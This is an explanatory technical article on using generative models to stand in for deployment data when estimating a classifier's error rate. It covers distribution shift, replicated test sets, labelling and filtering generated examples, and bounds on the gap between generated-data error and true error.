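# Generative models as proxies for deployment distributions when testing classifiers

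## Why classifiers are tested on stand-ins for deployment data

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" to an image of tissue, or "toxic" or "not toxic" to an online comment. Before releasing a classifier, its developer has to estimate how often it will be wrong in use. The developer does not yet have the inputs it will receive in use, so tests it on stand-ins. The usual stand-in is a set of real, labelled examples kept back from training. Another is a set of artificial examples from a generative model, which has learned from real data to produce more data of the same kind.

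In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying how classifiers perform in new surroundings, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to detect breast cancer in small square patches of lymph node tissue. The training patches came from three hospitals. The network was right on 93.2% of other patches from those hospitals, but on only 70.3% of patches from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Before release, a developer needs to know how often the classifier will be wrong at the hospital that buys it. A developer who had only the first figure would have predicted an error rate of about 7% at the new hospital, where it was actually about 30%.

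A larger test would not have helped, because the home test patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches. There were already 33,560 of them, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Still, the size of the drop needs to be interpreted cautiously. Koh and colleagues deliberately picked datasets with large drops and left out others, such as road scenes from different places, where the change did little harm. Their comparison also doesn't show whether the classifier does worse at a new hospital because it generalizes poorly or because that hospital's slides are harder to read.

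Newer pathology models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve foundation models, large networks that serve as a common base for many diagnostic tasks. They beat older networks on new kinds of data but still lost accuracy when the test data did not resemble the training data. Such models also retain a good deal of information about where a slide was made. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that de Jong and colleagues examined ten of them and, for all but one, could predict which medical centre a slide came from with 93–99% accuracy.

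An older study of chest X-rays shows why that matters. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled images from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The trained network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

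Zech and colleagues then checked whether the difference in pneumonia rates was to blame. They built training sets in which the two hospital systems differed only in how common pneumonia was. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. With a tenfold difference its score at home went up, and the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The held-out images had the same shortcut in them as the training images, so the test rewarded the network for using it. (In two of the study's five comparisons between home and outside data, on the other hand, there was no significant loss.)

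### The source distribution and the deployment distribution

Some notation makes the problem exact. Let x stand for an input, y for its true label and f for the classifier. The loss on one example is 1 if f(x) differs from y and 0 if the two agree. The deployment distribution, P, is the probability distribution of the inputs and true labels that the classifier will meet in use. The true error rate is the average loss over P, which is the same thing as the probability of a mistake on one random draw:

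R_P(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) from P.

The source distribution, S, is the one the developer's real data came from, and R_S(f) is the probability that f misclassifies a draw from S. In the lymph-node example, S covers three hospitals and P covers the fourth.

A test set is a finite list of n labelled examples, and the test error is the share of them that f gets wrong. If the examples are independent draws from S, and nobody used them to build or choose f, the test error is an unbiased estimate of R_S(f). Its distance from the number the developer wants has two parts:

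test error − R_P(f) = [test error − R_S(f)] + [R_S(f) − R_P(f)].

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The second does not depend on n, so a million more patches from the three hospitals would pin down R_S(f) very closely but leave the error rate at the fourth as uncertain as before. According to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, evaluations on COVID-19 X-rays often draw test images from the same population sample as the training images, which leaves the second bracket unmeasured.

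A difference between S and P is called distribution shift. Koh and colleagues describe both distributions as weighted mixtures of domains, such as hospitals, regions or groups of people. P may include a domain that is missing from S, as with the fourth hospital, or the two may contain the same domains in different proportions. Different proportions alone can change the error rate if the classifier does better on some domains than on others. One of their comment classifiers was right on 92.2% of comments overall, but on only 56.0% for the worst combination of label and demographic group. Its accuracy would be well below 92.2% on a website where such comments are common.

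Software engineers faced this problem well before machine learning researchers did. In reliability engineering, a program's operational profile is a probability distribution over the demands users will make on it and the conditions in which they will make them. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) defines the probability of failure as an average over that profile, so users with different profiles can face different failure rates from the same program. If the program is a classifier f and a failure is a wrong label, this average is R_P(f).

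The same tradition separates finding faults from estimating how often they will cause failures in use. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults were ones that appear on average once in about 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred of those would improve reliability less than removing one fault that appears every five years. Similarly, a test set filled with difficult cases may reveal many mistakes but can't be used to estimate R_P(f) unless the tester knows how often such cases occur in use and weights them accordingly.

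### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set

The second bracket can matter even when S and P differ less than two hospitals do. The best-known demonstration uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 very small photographs in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Researchers had been competing on its 10,000 test images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, made a second test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

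CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a pool of 80 million pictures sorted by search keyword, many of which CIFAR-10 had not used. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and took the 25 most common keywords in each class. One researcher took the role of the original student labellers and selected about 9,000 candidates using the original labelling instructions. A second reviewed the candidates and removed unclear ones. The team then sampled about 2,000 images, matching each keyword's share in CIFAR-10, and removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was finished.

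All 30 classifiers tested did worse on the new set. The VGG and ResNet networks, which were standard at the time, fell from about 93% accuracy to about 85%. The best model fell from 97% to 93%, which means its error rate more than doubled. Chance could not account for these drops, since with 2,000 images the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 90% is only a little over one percentage point either way.

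The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a gain of one point on the old test set went with a gain of about 1.6 points on the new one. This suggests that years of competition had not overfitted the models to the old test images, since overfitting should have lowered the latest models' accuracy most. Near-duplicates between the old training and test images could explain at most one point of the drop, and re-tuning a VGG network recovered about 0.6 points. Recht and colleagues attributed the rest to a small distribution shift, which they could not identify further. On this explanation, they had tried to sample from S but had sampled from a neighbouring distribution, on which the error rate was noticeably higher.

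The same group repeated the exercise on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reported drops of 11 to 14 points. The ImageNet drops have at least a partial explanation. The group wanted the new images to be as easy to recognise as the old ones, and measured ease by the share of human annotators who accepted an image's label. With about ten annotators per image, that share is noisy, so if the pool contains many hard images, some will look easy by chance and be included. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, asked 40 annotators per image and corrected for this effect, which left about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained. They did not study CIFAR-10, so its drop may or may not have a similar cause.

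The figures are for image classifiers from the 2010s and are a poor guide to current ones. They do show how hard it is to copy a distribution, even for careful people who have the original instructions and can draw on the original pool.

### Generative models as a source of test data

A generative model attempts the same copying by machine. Its makers fit it to real examples, and it then produces new ones, each of them a draw from a learned distribution, Q. Four families are in common use:

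- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a network that turns random numbers into, say, images and a rival that tries to pick these out from real ones; each improves in response to the other.
- A variational autoencoder squeezes every training example into a short code and learns to rebuild the example from it, so that new random codes yield new examples.
- A diffusion model learns to clean up examples that its makers have blurred with random noise, and generates by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up step by step.
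- A language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece at random according to the probabilities it assigns, given the text so far.

Testing requires generated data to include labels as well as inputs, so Q is a distribution over both. The generated-data error rate, R_Q(f), is the probability that f is marked wrong on a draw from Q. A correct prediction can be marked wrong because the label on a generated example can itself be a mistake.

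Once the generative model exists, a tester can produce as much data as the computing budget allows, so sampling error around R_Q(f) practically disappears. The difference between R_Q(f) and R_P(f) remains, and its size depends on how Q and P differ and on where f makes its mistakes. Since the generator learned from the developer's real data, Q resembles S unless somebody steers it elsewhere, though it will miss some of what is in S. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, point out that the GANs and autoencoders in earlier testing work capture the broad features of images but tend to filter out fine pixel-level changes, to which a classifier may well be sensitive.

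### Three uses of a generated test set

People ask generated test sets to do three rather different jobs, and the evidence for one does not transfer to the others.

The most modest use of a generator is to supply more draws from S when the real test set is small. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) addresses the case where the test set's owner cannot collect or label more data. A generator's only information about S comes from its training data and built-in assumptions, but those assumptions, for instance that similar patients have similar outcomes, can smooth out the accidents of a small sample. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) report accurate estimates even from a generator trained on the test set itself. They also recommend training several generators and using the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty.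 This precaution is needed because ten million images from a single generator trained on 200 real ones give a very precise value of R_Q(f) but no evidence that it is close to R_S(f).

A tester may instead want draws from a chosen part of S or from an altered version of it. The part is often a group of patients with too few real cases to test on. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) examines this case for predictions typical of intensive care, such as mortality and length of stay. It splits each group's real records, treats the score on the larger portion as the truth, and tests whether the score on the remaining 20% or the score on a large generated cohort is closer to it. To alter S, a tester changes one condition and holds the rest constant. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) mentions lighting,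 weather, blur and background as conditions to change.

Researchers can check the method where real data from the altered condition exist. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) uses generated images to mimic a change of scanner, among other shifts, and compares the resulting change in a classifier's performance with the change on real images. Across models and settings, the two had a correlation of 0.93, against 0.30 for the best conventional image distortion, which altered sharpness. Agreement on rank order was much weaker, with a Kendall's τ of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. The generated images therefore predicted the rough size of a drop better than they predicted which of two similar cases would suffer more.

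The most ambitious use of a generator is to imitate future deployment data that the tester cannot yet obtain, such as images from a scanner that is not yet on the market or records from a hospital that has not shared them. Van Breugel and colleagues include future scenarios among the uses of their method, and warn that anyone relying on the result needs to think carefully about the assumptions behind the simulated shift. The tester has no examples from P to fit the generator to, and none to check it against until the classifier is in use. The tester therefore has to assume what the future will look like, and R_Q(f) is the error rate the classifier would have if that assumption were right. Van Breugel and colleagues think such a test can still reveal trends across scenarios when its absolute figures are wrong, which seems reasonable where the trend does not depend on the same assumption. Reliability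 engineers similarly treat their forecasts of use as provisional. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes how they count the inputs that actually arrive after release and correct the operational profile to match.

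## How a generated test set is made and labelled

To make a generated test set, the tester picks real data to learn from, trains or selects a generator, specifies the classes or conditions to produce, draws samples, labels them and discards unusable ones. The tester then runs the classifier on the remaining samples. The classifier's score depends on all the earlier choices, because together they determine Q.

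### From real data to a score

*Data generator based on RBF network* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2014) describes a simple generator for data tables, in which each row is a case and each column an attribute. The program represents the real rows with bell-shaped distributions called Gaussian kernels, each covering rows of a single class. For each kernel, it records the centre, the class, the share of real rows that belong to it and how far they spread in each column. To make new rows, it draws random values around the centres and gives each row the class of its kernel. The classes keep their proportions from the real data unless the user sets others.

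Neural generators are more complex, but the tester still has to make the same decisions, starting with which real data to use. The method in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* trains the generator on the real test set and does not require the classifier's training data. This separation is sensible because a generator trained on the classifier's own training set would tend to produce examples similar to those the classifier has already learned, and the score would probably be too high.

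Conditioning a generator means specifying what kind of example it should produce. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) conditioned three families of image generators, each in a different way. For the variational autoencoder, they started from the code of a real test image whose class they knew. They gave the GAN the desired class along with its random numbers. They gave Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns text into images, a written prompt describing the class. Stable Diffusion's guidance scale controls how closely it follows the prompt. Higher values produce images that match the prompt better but vary less, which makes the labels more reliable but Q narrower.

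With tabular data, testers can also use conditioning to imitate a new population. Suppose a tester knows that patients' ages at another hospital are roughly normally distributed around 50, but knows nothing else about those patients. Van Breugel and colleagues would draw ages from that distribution and have the generator fill in the other columns for each age. This assumes that patients of a given age are alike at the two hospitals. If the second hospital receives more severe cases at every age, the generated patients will be too healthy.

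A tester who generates equal numbers from each class has to weight the results by how common each class is in deployment. If a classifier misses 10% of tumours and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy tissue, its error rate on a balanced test set is 5.5%. If 2% of samples in deployment contain a tumour, the weighted error rate is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 1.2%.

The way samples are drawn changes Q even when the network is fixed. Huang and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and compared its generated images with real ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart the visual features of two sets of images are. The distance was 0.96 when they drew codes from an estimated distribution of the real images' codes. It rose to 141 when they drew codes uniformly, and many of the resulting images were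 hard to recognise.

Many testing tools search for errors instead of drawing images at random. Maryam and colleagues' program starts from an image the classifier gets right and makes random changes to the image's latent code. In each round it keeps the variants with the smallest gap between the classifier's confidence in the intended class and in its next-best guess, recombines them and changes them again. If the search stalls, it makes bigger changes. It stops at the first image the classifier gets wrong. This is a good way to find faults, but how often it finds one depends on how thoroughly it searches, so that rate can't be used as an estimate of R_Q(f).

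### Where the generator's information comes from

Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that a generator trained on the test set adds no new information, but they use a toy example to explain how its estimates can still be better. The test set contains many points from one class, which lie along a curve, and only a few from another, which lie along a similar curve some distance away. The classifier's measured accuracy on the second class depends heavily on which few points happened to be included. A generator can learn the shape of the curve from the first class, so it only needs the second class's points to estimate how far away the second curve is.

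The estimate improves if the curves have the same shape, but testers often single out a group of patients because they suspect that it is different. If a disease takes a different course in that group, a generator that fills the gaps with what it has learned from other patients may remove the difference. An estimate from the small real sample is noisy, but it is not systematically biased towards the majority. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail when there are only a handful of examples.

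Robnik-Šikonja's generator gives each column a separate spread within a kernel and assumes that the columns vary independently there. If the taller patients within a kernel are also heavier, the generated patients will not show that relationship, and some will have combinations of height and weight that rarely occur. Robnik-Šikonja presents artificial data as an aid to tasks such as tuning and simulation, but says that some problems of scarce data come from underrepresentation itself and have no solution. For example, a disease subtype that is missing from the sample will also be missing from Q, unless the generator produces it by chance.

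A pretrained generator adds observations from outside the tester's own data. Stable Diffusion learned from a huge collection of captioned images, so it can produce a snowy road without any examples from the tester. But it learned how snowy roads look in that collection, and they may look different to the camera on a particular car. The camera records thousands of dull, badly lit frames that nobody would post online. A test set made from more attractive pictures could easily underestimate the classifier's error rate, and the tester would need real frames to find out.

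A pretrained generator's output is also harder to keep separate from the classifier's training data. If both models learned from images on the web, they may have some training photographs in common, and a generated image may closely resemble one the classifier has already seen. With a real test set, a developer can search for duplicates, as the team that rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set did. For generated images, the tester would need access to both models' training data, and even then the search might miss a generated variation on a training photograph.

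### Labels for invented examples

The cheapest label is the class that the tester requested. It is wrong whenever the generator produces something else, such as a 1 instead of a 7. Let e be the classifier's true error rate on the generated inputs and q the share of inputs with a wrong label. Assume that there are two classes and that label errors are independent of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier then appears to be wrong in two cases: when it errs and the label is right, and when it is right and the label is wrong. Adding their probabilities gives

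measured error = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q.

If the true error rate is 2% and 3% of labels are wrong, the measured error rate is 0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.88%. This is more than twice the true rate, and 60% of the apparent mistakes are correct answers with wrong labels.

Label errors also make improvements look smaller. Halving the true error rate to 1% would lower the measured rate only from 4.88% to 3.94%. A tester who knows q can calculate the true error rate as e = (measured error − q)/(1 − 2q), but the result is very sensitive to q. If the measured error is 4.88%, assuming that 2% of the labels are wrong gives a true error rate of 3%, while assuming 4% gives just under 1%.

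Human reviewers can check the labels, but checking all of them would sacrifice the main advantage of generated data, its quantity. In this example, they would need to check only the images on which the classifier and the label disagree, about 488 out of 10,000. They would confirm 194 of these as classifier mistakes, for an error rate of 1.94%, and miss only the six or so images where both give the same wrong class.

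A stronger model can label examples much faster than people can, but its error rate has to be well below that of the classifier under test, and the two should not make the same mistakes. Models that learned from similar data may well fail on the same images. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 2% of images, and the labelling model makes half of the same mistakes and no others. The measured error will be 1%. Shared errors like these make the classifier look better than it is, whereas independent label errors make it look worse. Reviewing the classifier's apparent mistakes will not reveal the shared errors, because they are counted as correct answers.

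DeepXplore, an early tool for testing neural networks, has the same weakness. It needs several networks trained on the same data and looks for inputs on which they disagree (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*). If two networks give different labels, at least one must be wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong label.

How often requested labels are wrong depends on the generator and the task. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people assess images from five testing tools, with two people assessing each image. The images showed handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, house numbers or everyday objects. Each tool started from an image of one known class, the digit 5 or a pizza, and altered it until a classifier misclassified it. One tool, Sinvad,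 made its house numbers by altering the codes of a variational autoencoder. People accepted 90% of these as house numbers, but only 9% of the accepted images still showed a 5. For handwritten digits, the figure was 58%. Another tool, which uses a GAN, kept the label on all 20 of its pizza images.

These figures cannot be used as estimates of q for ordinary generated test sets, because Riccio and Tonella looked only at images that seemed to fool a classifier, and wrong labels are more common among those. In the example above, only 3% of all labels are wrong, but 60% of the labels on apparent mistakes are. The study does show that a tester should have someone look at the failures from such a tool before reporting them.

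People also sometimes disagree about what an image shows. Depending on the tool, the two assessors agreed on whether an image was a valid house number for only 68–76% of the images, and Riccio and Tonella left out the rest. That is reasonable in a study of testing tools, but in a test set it would remove many of the hardest images and make the classifier's error rate look lower.

For some tasks, no one can check whether an individual generated label is correct. In a test set of intensive-care patients, for example, the generator produces the outcome as another column in each patient's record. If a generated patient dies, a doctor cannot say whether that outcome is correct, because the patient does not exist and some real patients with the same readings survive. A tester can only check whether generated patients of a certain kind die about as often as real ones.

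### Filters for invalid examples

Some generated examples have no correct label. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A picture of a car is invalid for an animal classifier. The classifier will still name an animal, but the tester will learn nothing from the answer.

Dola and colleagues proposed a way to catch such inputs automatically. They train a variational autoencoder on the same data as the classifier and calculate how probable each test image is, given the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild it. Images unlike the training data usually receive a low probability. They choose a cut-off by running the autoencoder on real images from the task and on unrelated images, such as clothing when the task is handwritten digits, and taking the value that best separates the two. The filter made each kind of error less than 2% of the time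 on handwritten digits and no more than about 6% of the time on house numbers.

Dola and colleagues then applied the autoencoder to tests from three tools that did not check whether their tests were realistic. It rejected 42% of the tests on average, and all the tests from one tool. They also built the autoencoder into DeepXplore's search, so that it looked for images that both caused a mistake and had a high probability. From the same 200 starting images, the modified version found 5.6 times as many valid tests as the original for handwritten digits, and 1.6 times as many for house numbers.

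The same autoencoder guided the search and evaluated the results, so the gain is only as meaningful as the autoencoder's measure of validity. A second density model rejected every handwritten digit from DLFuzz, a tool that adds slight noise to images, while the autoencoder rejected at most 46% of them for any classifier. Dola and colleagues also point out that an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 can give house numbers a higher probability than the photographs it was trained on. They chose their two datasets partly because this problem does not occur with them.

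Huang and colleagues use a density model to choose where to test as well as what to reject. Their method, hierarchical distribution-aware testing, has three stages:

1. An autoencoder compresses the real images into codes, and a statistical estimate shows where the codes are dense.
2. The tester ranks the real images by density multiplied by a measure of how easily a small change might fool the classifier, and takes the highest-ranking ones as starting points.
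3. A search program alters the pixels of each starting image within a fixed limit, looking for changes that cause a mistake but are hard to see.

The limit is smaller than the distance between any two real images of different classes, so the altered image should still deserve its original label. By the autoencoder's standard, 99.3% of the method's failures on handwritten digits and all of its failures on house numbers were valid. Huang and colleagues report corresponding figures of 22.5% and 11.3% for the method of Dola and colleagues. That method discards anything below its cut-off, so the two teams presumably count at different stages, and the comparison is weak evidence about the tests a user would finally receive.

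A third approach in the same experiment searched directly among an autoencoder's codes and did almost as well on validity, with 98.5% and 100%. But it changed the house numbers by about eight times the permitted distance on average, and one digit that started as a 7 ended up looking like a 1. A density filter can't catch this kind of error because it checks whether an image looks like a digit, without checking which digit it is. The method of Huang and colleagues largely avoids the problem by staying close to real images. Staying close also means that it measures how well a classifier withstands tiny changes to typical images, rather than its error rate on new ones.

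Filters also reject images that people accept. One of the tools that Riccio and Tonella examined redraws house numbers as black-and-white outlines. The assessors agreed on 76 of these images and recognised a house number in 46 of them. Both filters rejected all 46. In another case, a tool changed the plain black background of handwritten digits. People accepted 75 of these images, but the filter from Dola and colleagues rejected 65 of those. Filters can also be too lenient. They accepted every image in a set of object images from Sinvad, including four that people agreed showed no real object. Overall, the filters agreed with people 78% of the time.

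Wrongly rejected images are the more serious problem for someone estimating an error rate. Dola and colleagues explain that the classifier had few training examples similar to a low-density image. It is therefore more likely to get such an image wrong. Suppose a tenth of the inputs in use are unusual but real, and the classifier gets 11% of those wrong and 1% of the others. Its true error rate is 2%. A filter that removes all the unusual inputs will lower the measured rate to 1%, and the tester will have no sign that anything is missing.

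The filter belongs in the test only when the deployed system also filters its inputs. Dola and colleagues suggest putting a similar filter in front of the finished classifier, so that the system returns an error message instead of a guess when an input is too unusual. The error rate on accepted inputs is then useful, provided the tester also reports how many real inputs the system will reject.

### Omitted modes, thin tails and copied examples

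A filter can only remove examples, so it cannot supply those the generator never produces. GANs are notorious for mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a limited range of convincing images. A GAN trained on street scenes might produce excellent cars but no cyclists, and a classifier that cannot recognise cyclists would then pass the test.

An early check of how many different images a GAN can produce uses the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday. If a generator can produce N equally likely images, the chance of a repeat in a batch of s is approximately 1 − exp(−s²/2N). A tester who finds near-identical images in half of all batches of 400 can conclude that N is only about 115,000. In practice some images are more likely than others, so the repeats may come from a small set of images that the generator produces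 often. A generator with no repeats could also still omit a whole category, such as cyclists.

Maryam and colleagues report that diffusion models are less prone to mode collapse. In their experiments, simpler generators were good enough for handwritten digits and house numbers, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet diffusion models produced up to 80% more valid images with the right label. This is good evidence that the images are usable, but not that they include enough rare cases. A high guidance scale will make those cases even rarer.

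A generator's designers can also remove rare cases on purpose. Robnik-Šikonja's program discards any kernel that represents too few real rows, to avoid overfitting. This may remove a small group of patients with an uncommon condition. Maryam and colleagues keep their codes within the range that occurred during training, which prevents unrealistic images but also limits how unusual a realistic one can be.

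The opposite defect is copying. The kernels in Robnik-Šikonja's program are at first so narrow that new rows would nearly repeat existing ones, so he widens them. Larger generators can also memorise their training examples. If these come from the classifier's training data, the classifier will do better than it should. If they come from the real test set, R_Q(f) will simply be close to the ordinary test error.

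## How far the score on generated data can lie from the true error rate

The gap between the true error rate and the measured error on a generated test set is the sum of three differences:

R_P(f) − measured error = [R_P(f) − R_S(f)] + [R_S(f) − R_Q(f)] + [R_Q(f) − measured error].

In order, these are the effect of distribution shift, the effect of the generator's faults (missing inputs, distorted inputs and wrong labels), and sampling error. Only sampling error shrinks as the tester generates more data.

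Suppose that a classifier looks for tumours in patches of tissue. It is wrong on 1% of ordinary patches, but on 40% of patches with an air bubble under the glass. Bubbles occur in 0.5% of patches from the hospitals that supplied the real data, and the generator never produces them. At the hospital that buys the classifier they are twice as common, at 1%. The three distributions are otherwise the same, and every label is correct. Then:

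- R_Q(f) = 1.000%
- R_S(f) = 0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 40% = 1.195%
- R_P(f) = 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.390%

Shift and the generator each account for 0.195 percentage points of the gap. If the tester generates ten million patches, the 95% confidence interval around the measured error is about 0.006 points either way, but the gap remains 0.39 points. The test contains no bubble patches, which will cause more than a quarter of the classifier's mistakes in use.

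The differences can also cancel out. If 0.4% of the generated labels were wrong, R_Q(f) would be 1.392%, almost exactly the true error rate, but only by accident. Correcting the labels would then make the estimate worse.

### The total variation bound

The total variation distance between P and Q, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. It limits how far apart the two error rates can be:

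|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

To prove this, let A be the set of all labelled examples that f gets wrong. Then R_P(f) is the probability of A under P, and R_Q(f) is its probability under Q. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under P and Q, so R_P(f) and R_Q(f) differ by at most TV.

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, prove a version of this bound for losses that range from 0 to some maximum M. For any threshold t, a loss above t is an event, so its probabilities under P and Q differ by at most TV. The average loss is the integral of this probability over t from 0 to M, so the two average losses differ by at most M × TV.

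In the tissue example, TV(P, Q) is 1%, because a bubble has a probability of 1% under P and 0 under Q, and no other event has a larger difference. A tester who knew this could conclude that the true error rate was between 0% and 2%. The actual gap also depends on how much worse the classifier does on bubbles, so it is only 0.01 × (40% − 1%) = 0.39 points. A classifier that got every bubble patch wrong and every other patch right would reach the bound, with an error rate of 0% on generated data and 1% in use. The bound therefore cannot be tighter unless the tester knows something about where f makes its mistakes.

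Wrong labels also add to TV. If a generator produced perfect images with unambiguous content but gave 3% of them the wrong label, TV would be 3%.

In practice, nobody knows TV for realistic data. Kua and Song, who study generated images as extra training data, point out that they cannot compute it directly on images, and that the Fréchet Inception Distance does not estimate it. TV is at least the difference between any classifier's error rates on real and generated data, but a guarantee requires an upper limit, which must be very low to be useful. If the error on generated data is 1%, a TV of 5% would allow a true error rate as high as 6%.

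### Coverage and density ratios

Q covers P if it gives positive probability to every region of inputs and labels to which P does. A tester can then correct for wrong proportions by weighting each generated example by the density ratio, w(x, y) = p(x, y)/q(x, y), where p and q are the probability densities of P and Q. The ratio is the number of times more common an example is in deployment than in the generator's output. Multiplying q by w gives p, so the weighted average loss over Q equals the ordinary average loss over P:

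R_P(f) = average of w(x, y) × loss(x, y), for (x, y) from Q.

Suppose a better generator puts a bubble in 0.1% of its patches. Each bubble patch gets a weight of 1%/0.1% = 10, and each ordinary patch a weight of 99%/99.9%, or about 0.991. The weighted error rate is 0.001 × 10 × 40% + 0.999 × 0.991 × 1% = 1.39%, which is correct. With ten million patches, sampling error would be only about 0.01 percentage points.

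Formal coverage is of little use when the density ratio is very large. The formula would also hold if bubbles appeared in one generated patch in a million, but ten million patches would then include only about ten bubbles, each with a weight of 10,000. The classifier would get about four of them wrong, and each mistake would add 0.1 points to the estimate. A tester who saw two mistakes would report 1.19%, and one who saw seven would report 1.69%.

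To set the weights, the tester also needs to know how common bubbles are in deployment. Even then, the generated bubbles have to be as difficult to classify as real ones. If the classifier is wrong on only 20% of the generated bubbles, the weighted estimate falls to 1.19%. Finer weights could correct this by counting the more difficult bubbles more heavily, if the generator produces any.

If the generator never produces bubbles, there are no bubble patches to weight. Imagine a second classifier that gives the same answers as the first on ordinary patches but makes no mistakes on bubbles. Its true error rate is 0.99%, against 1.39% for the first. The two classifiers give identical answers on every generated patch, so no calculation from those answers can distinguish them, however many patches there are. A tester who knows that 1% of deployment inputs are missing from Q can still bound the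 true error rate between 0.99% and 1.99%, depending on how many of those inputs the classifier gets wrong.

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error is theoretically and practically doable*. They combine generated data with a few real labelled examples and divide the data space into regions, one around each real example. In each region, they measure the difference between the classifier's loss on generated examples and its loss on real ones. When both kinds of data are plentiful, the true error rate is at least the error rate on generated data minus the average of these differences.

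The theorem assumes that generated examples fall into each region with the same probability as real ones, and therefore that the generator covers every region where real examples occur. The real probabilities are unknown, so in practice the generator's probabilities stand in for them. If the generator never produces bubbles, this amounts to assuming that bubbles never occur in real data.

The result is also a lower bound on the true error rate, while a developer deciding on a release needs to know how high that rate might be. Hoang Thanh and colleagues give an upper bound on a different quantity, the average of the real error rates in each region, weighted by the generator's proportions. They argue that this average equals the true error rate as the regions become very small. The two differ in the tissue example because regions containing bubbles have zero weight however small they are, so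 the average stays at 1.000% while the true error rate is 1.390%.

### What an uncovered region allows

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) examines how missing coverage affects classifiers with two classes. The paper is about training on generated data, but its central results compare a classifier's error on generated data with its error on real data, so they also apply to testing. The results assume that a generated input has the same label probabilities as an identical real one, so labelling errors by the generator would be an additional problem.

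The Bayes classifier always chooses the more probable label. No classifier can have a lower error rate, although it still makes mistakes when the label is uncertain. A classifier's excess error is its error rate minus the Bayes classifier's.

When Q covers P and the density ratio never exceeds a constant C, the true error rate is at most C times the error rate on generated data, or R_P(f) ≤ C × R_Q(f), because each mistake counts at most C times as much under P as under Q. For the generator with bubbles in 0.1% of its patches, C is 10 and R_Q(f) is 1.039%, so the true error rate cannot exceed 10.4%. This bound is loose, but the tester needs only C and R_Q(f) to compute it.

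Odunlami and colleagues apply the same step to the training loss to show that a classifier trained on generated data improves on real data at the usual rate, up to a constant factor. If the ratio has no maximum but its square has a finite average, their limit on excess error is weaker, because it is proportional to the fourth root of a training-error term instead of its square root. If that term is 0.0001, for example, the square root is 0.01 and the fourth root is 0.1.

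Suppose that Q covers only part of P, and that a classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier on everything the generator can produce but assigns the less probable label everywhere else. The two classifiers have the same error rate on generated data because they differ only on inputs that never appear there. Few real families of classifiers will contain this exact classifier, but a flexible family may contain one that differs from it on at most a small share ε of inputs under both P and Q. Odunlami and colleagues prove that such a classifier has an excess error of at most ε on generated data and comes within ε of the most mistakes possible on the uncovered part of P, which in the tissue example is the 1% of patches with bubbles.

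If Q covers none of P, the same construction extends to every real input. A flexible enough family then contains a classifier with an excess error of at most ε on generated data for which

R_P(f) ≥ 1 − R_P(Bayes classifier) − ε.

When the Bayes classifier makes no mistakes, this classifier is wrong on almost every real input. No nontrivial bound on the gap between generated-data error and real error therefore holds for every classifier in the family. More generated data would not help, because this classifier and the good one would do equally well on all of it. The theorem proves that such a classifier exists but does not show that ordinary training would find it.

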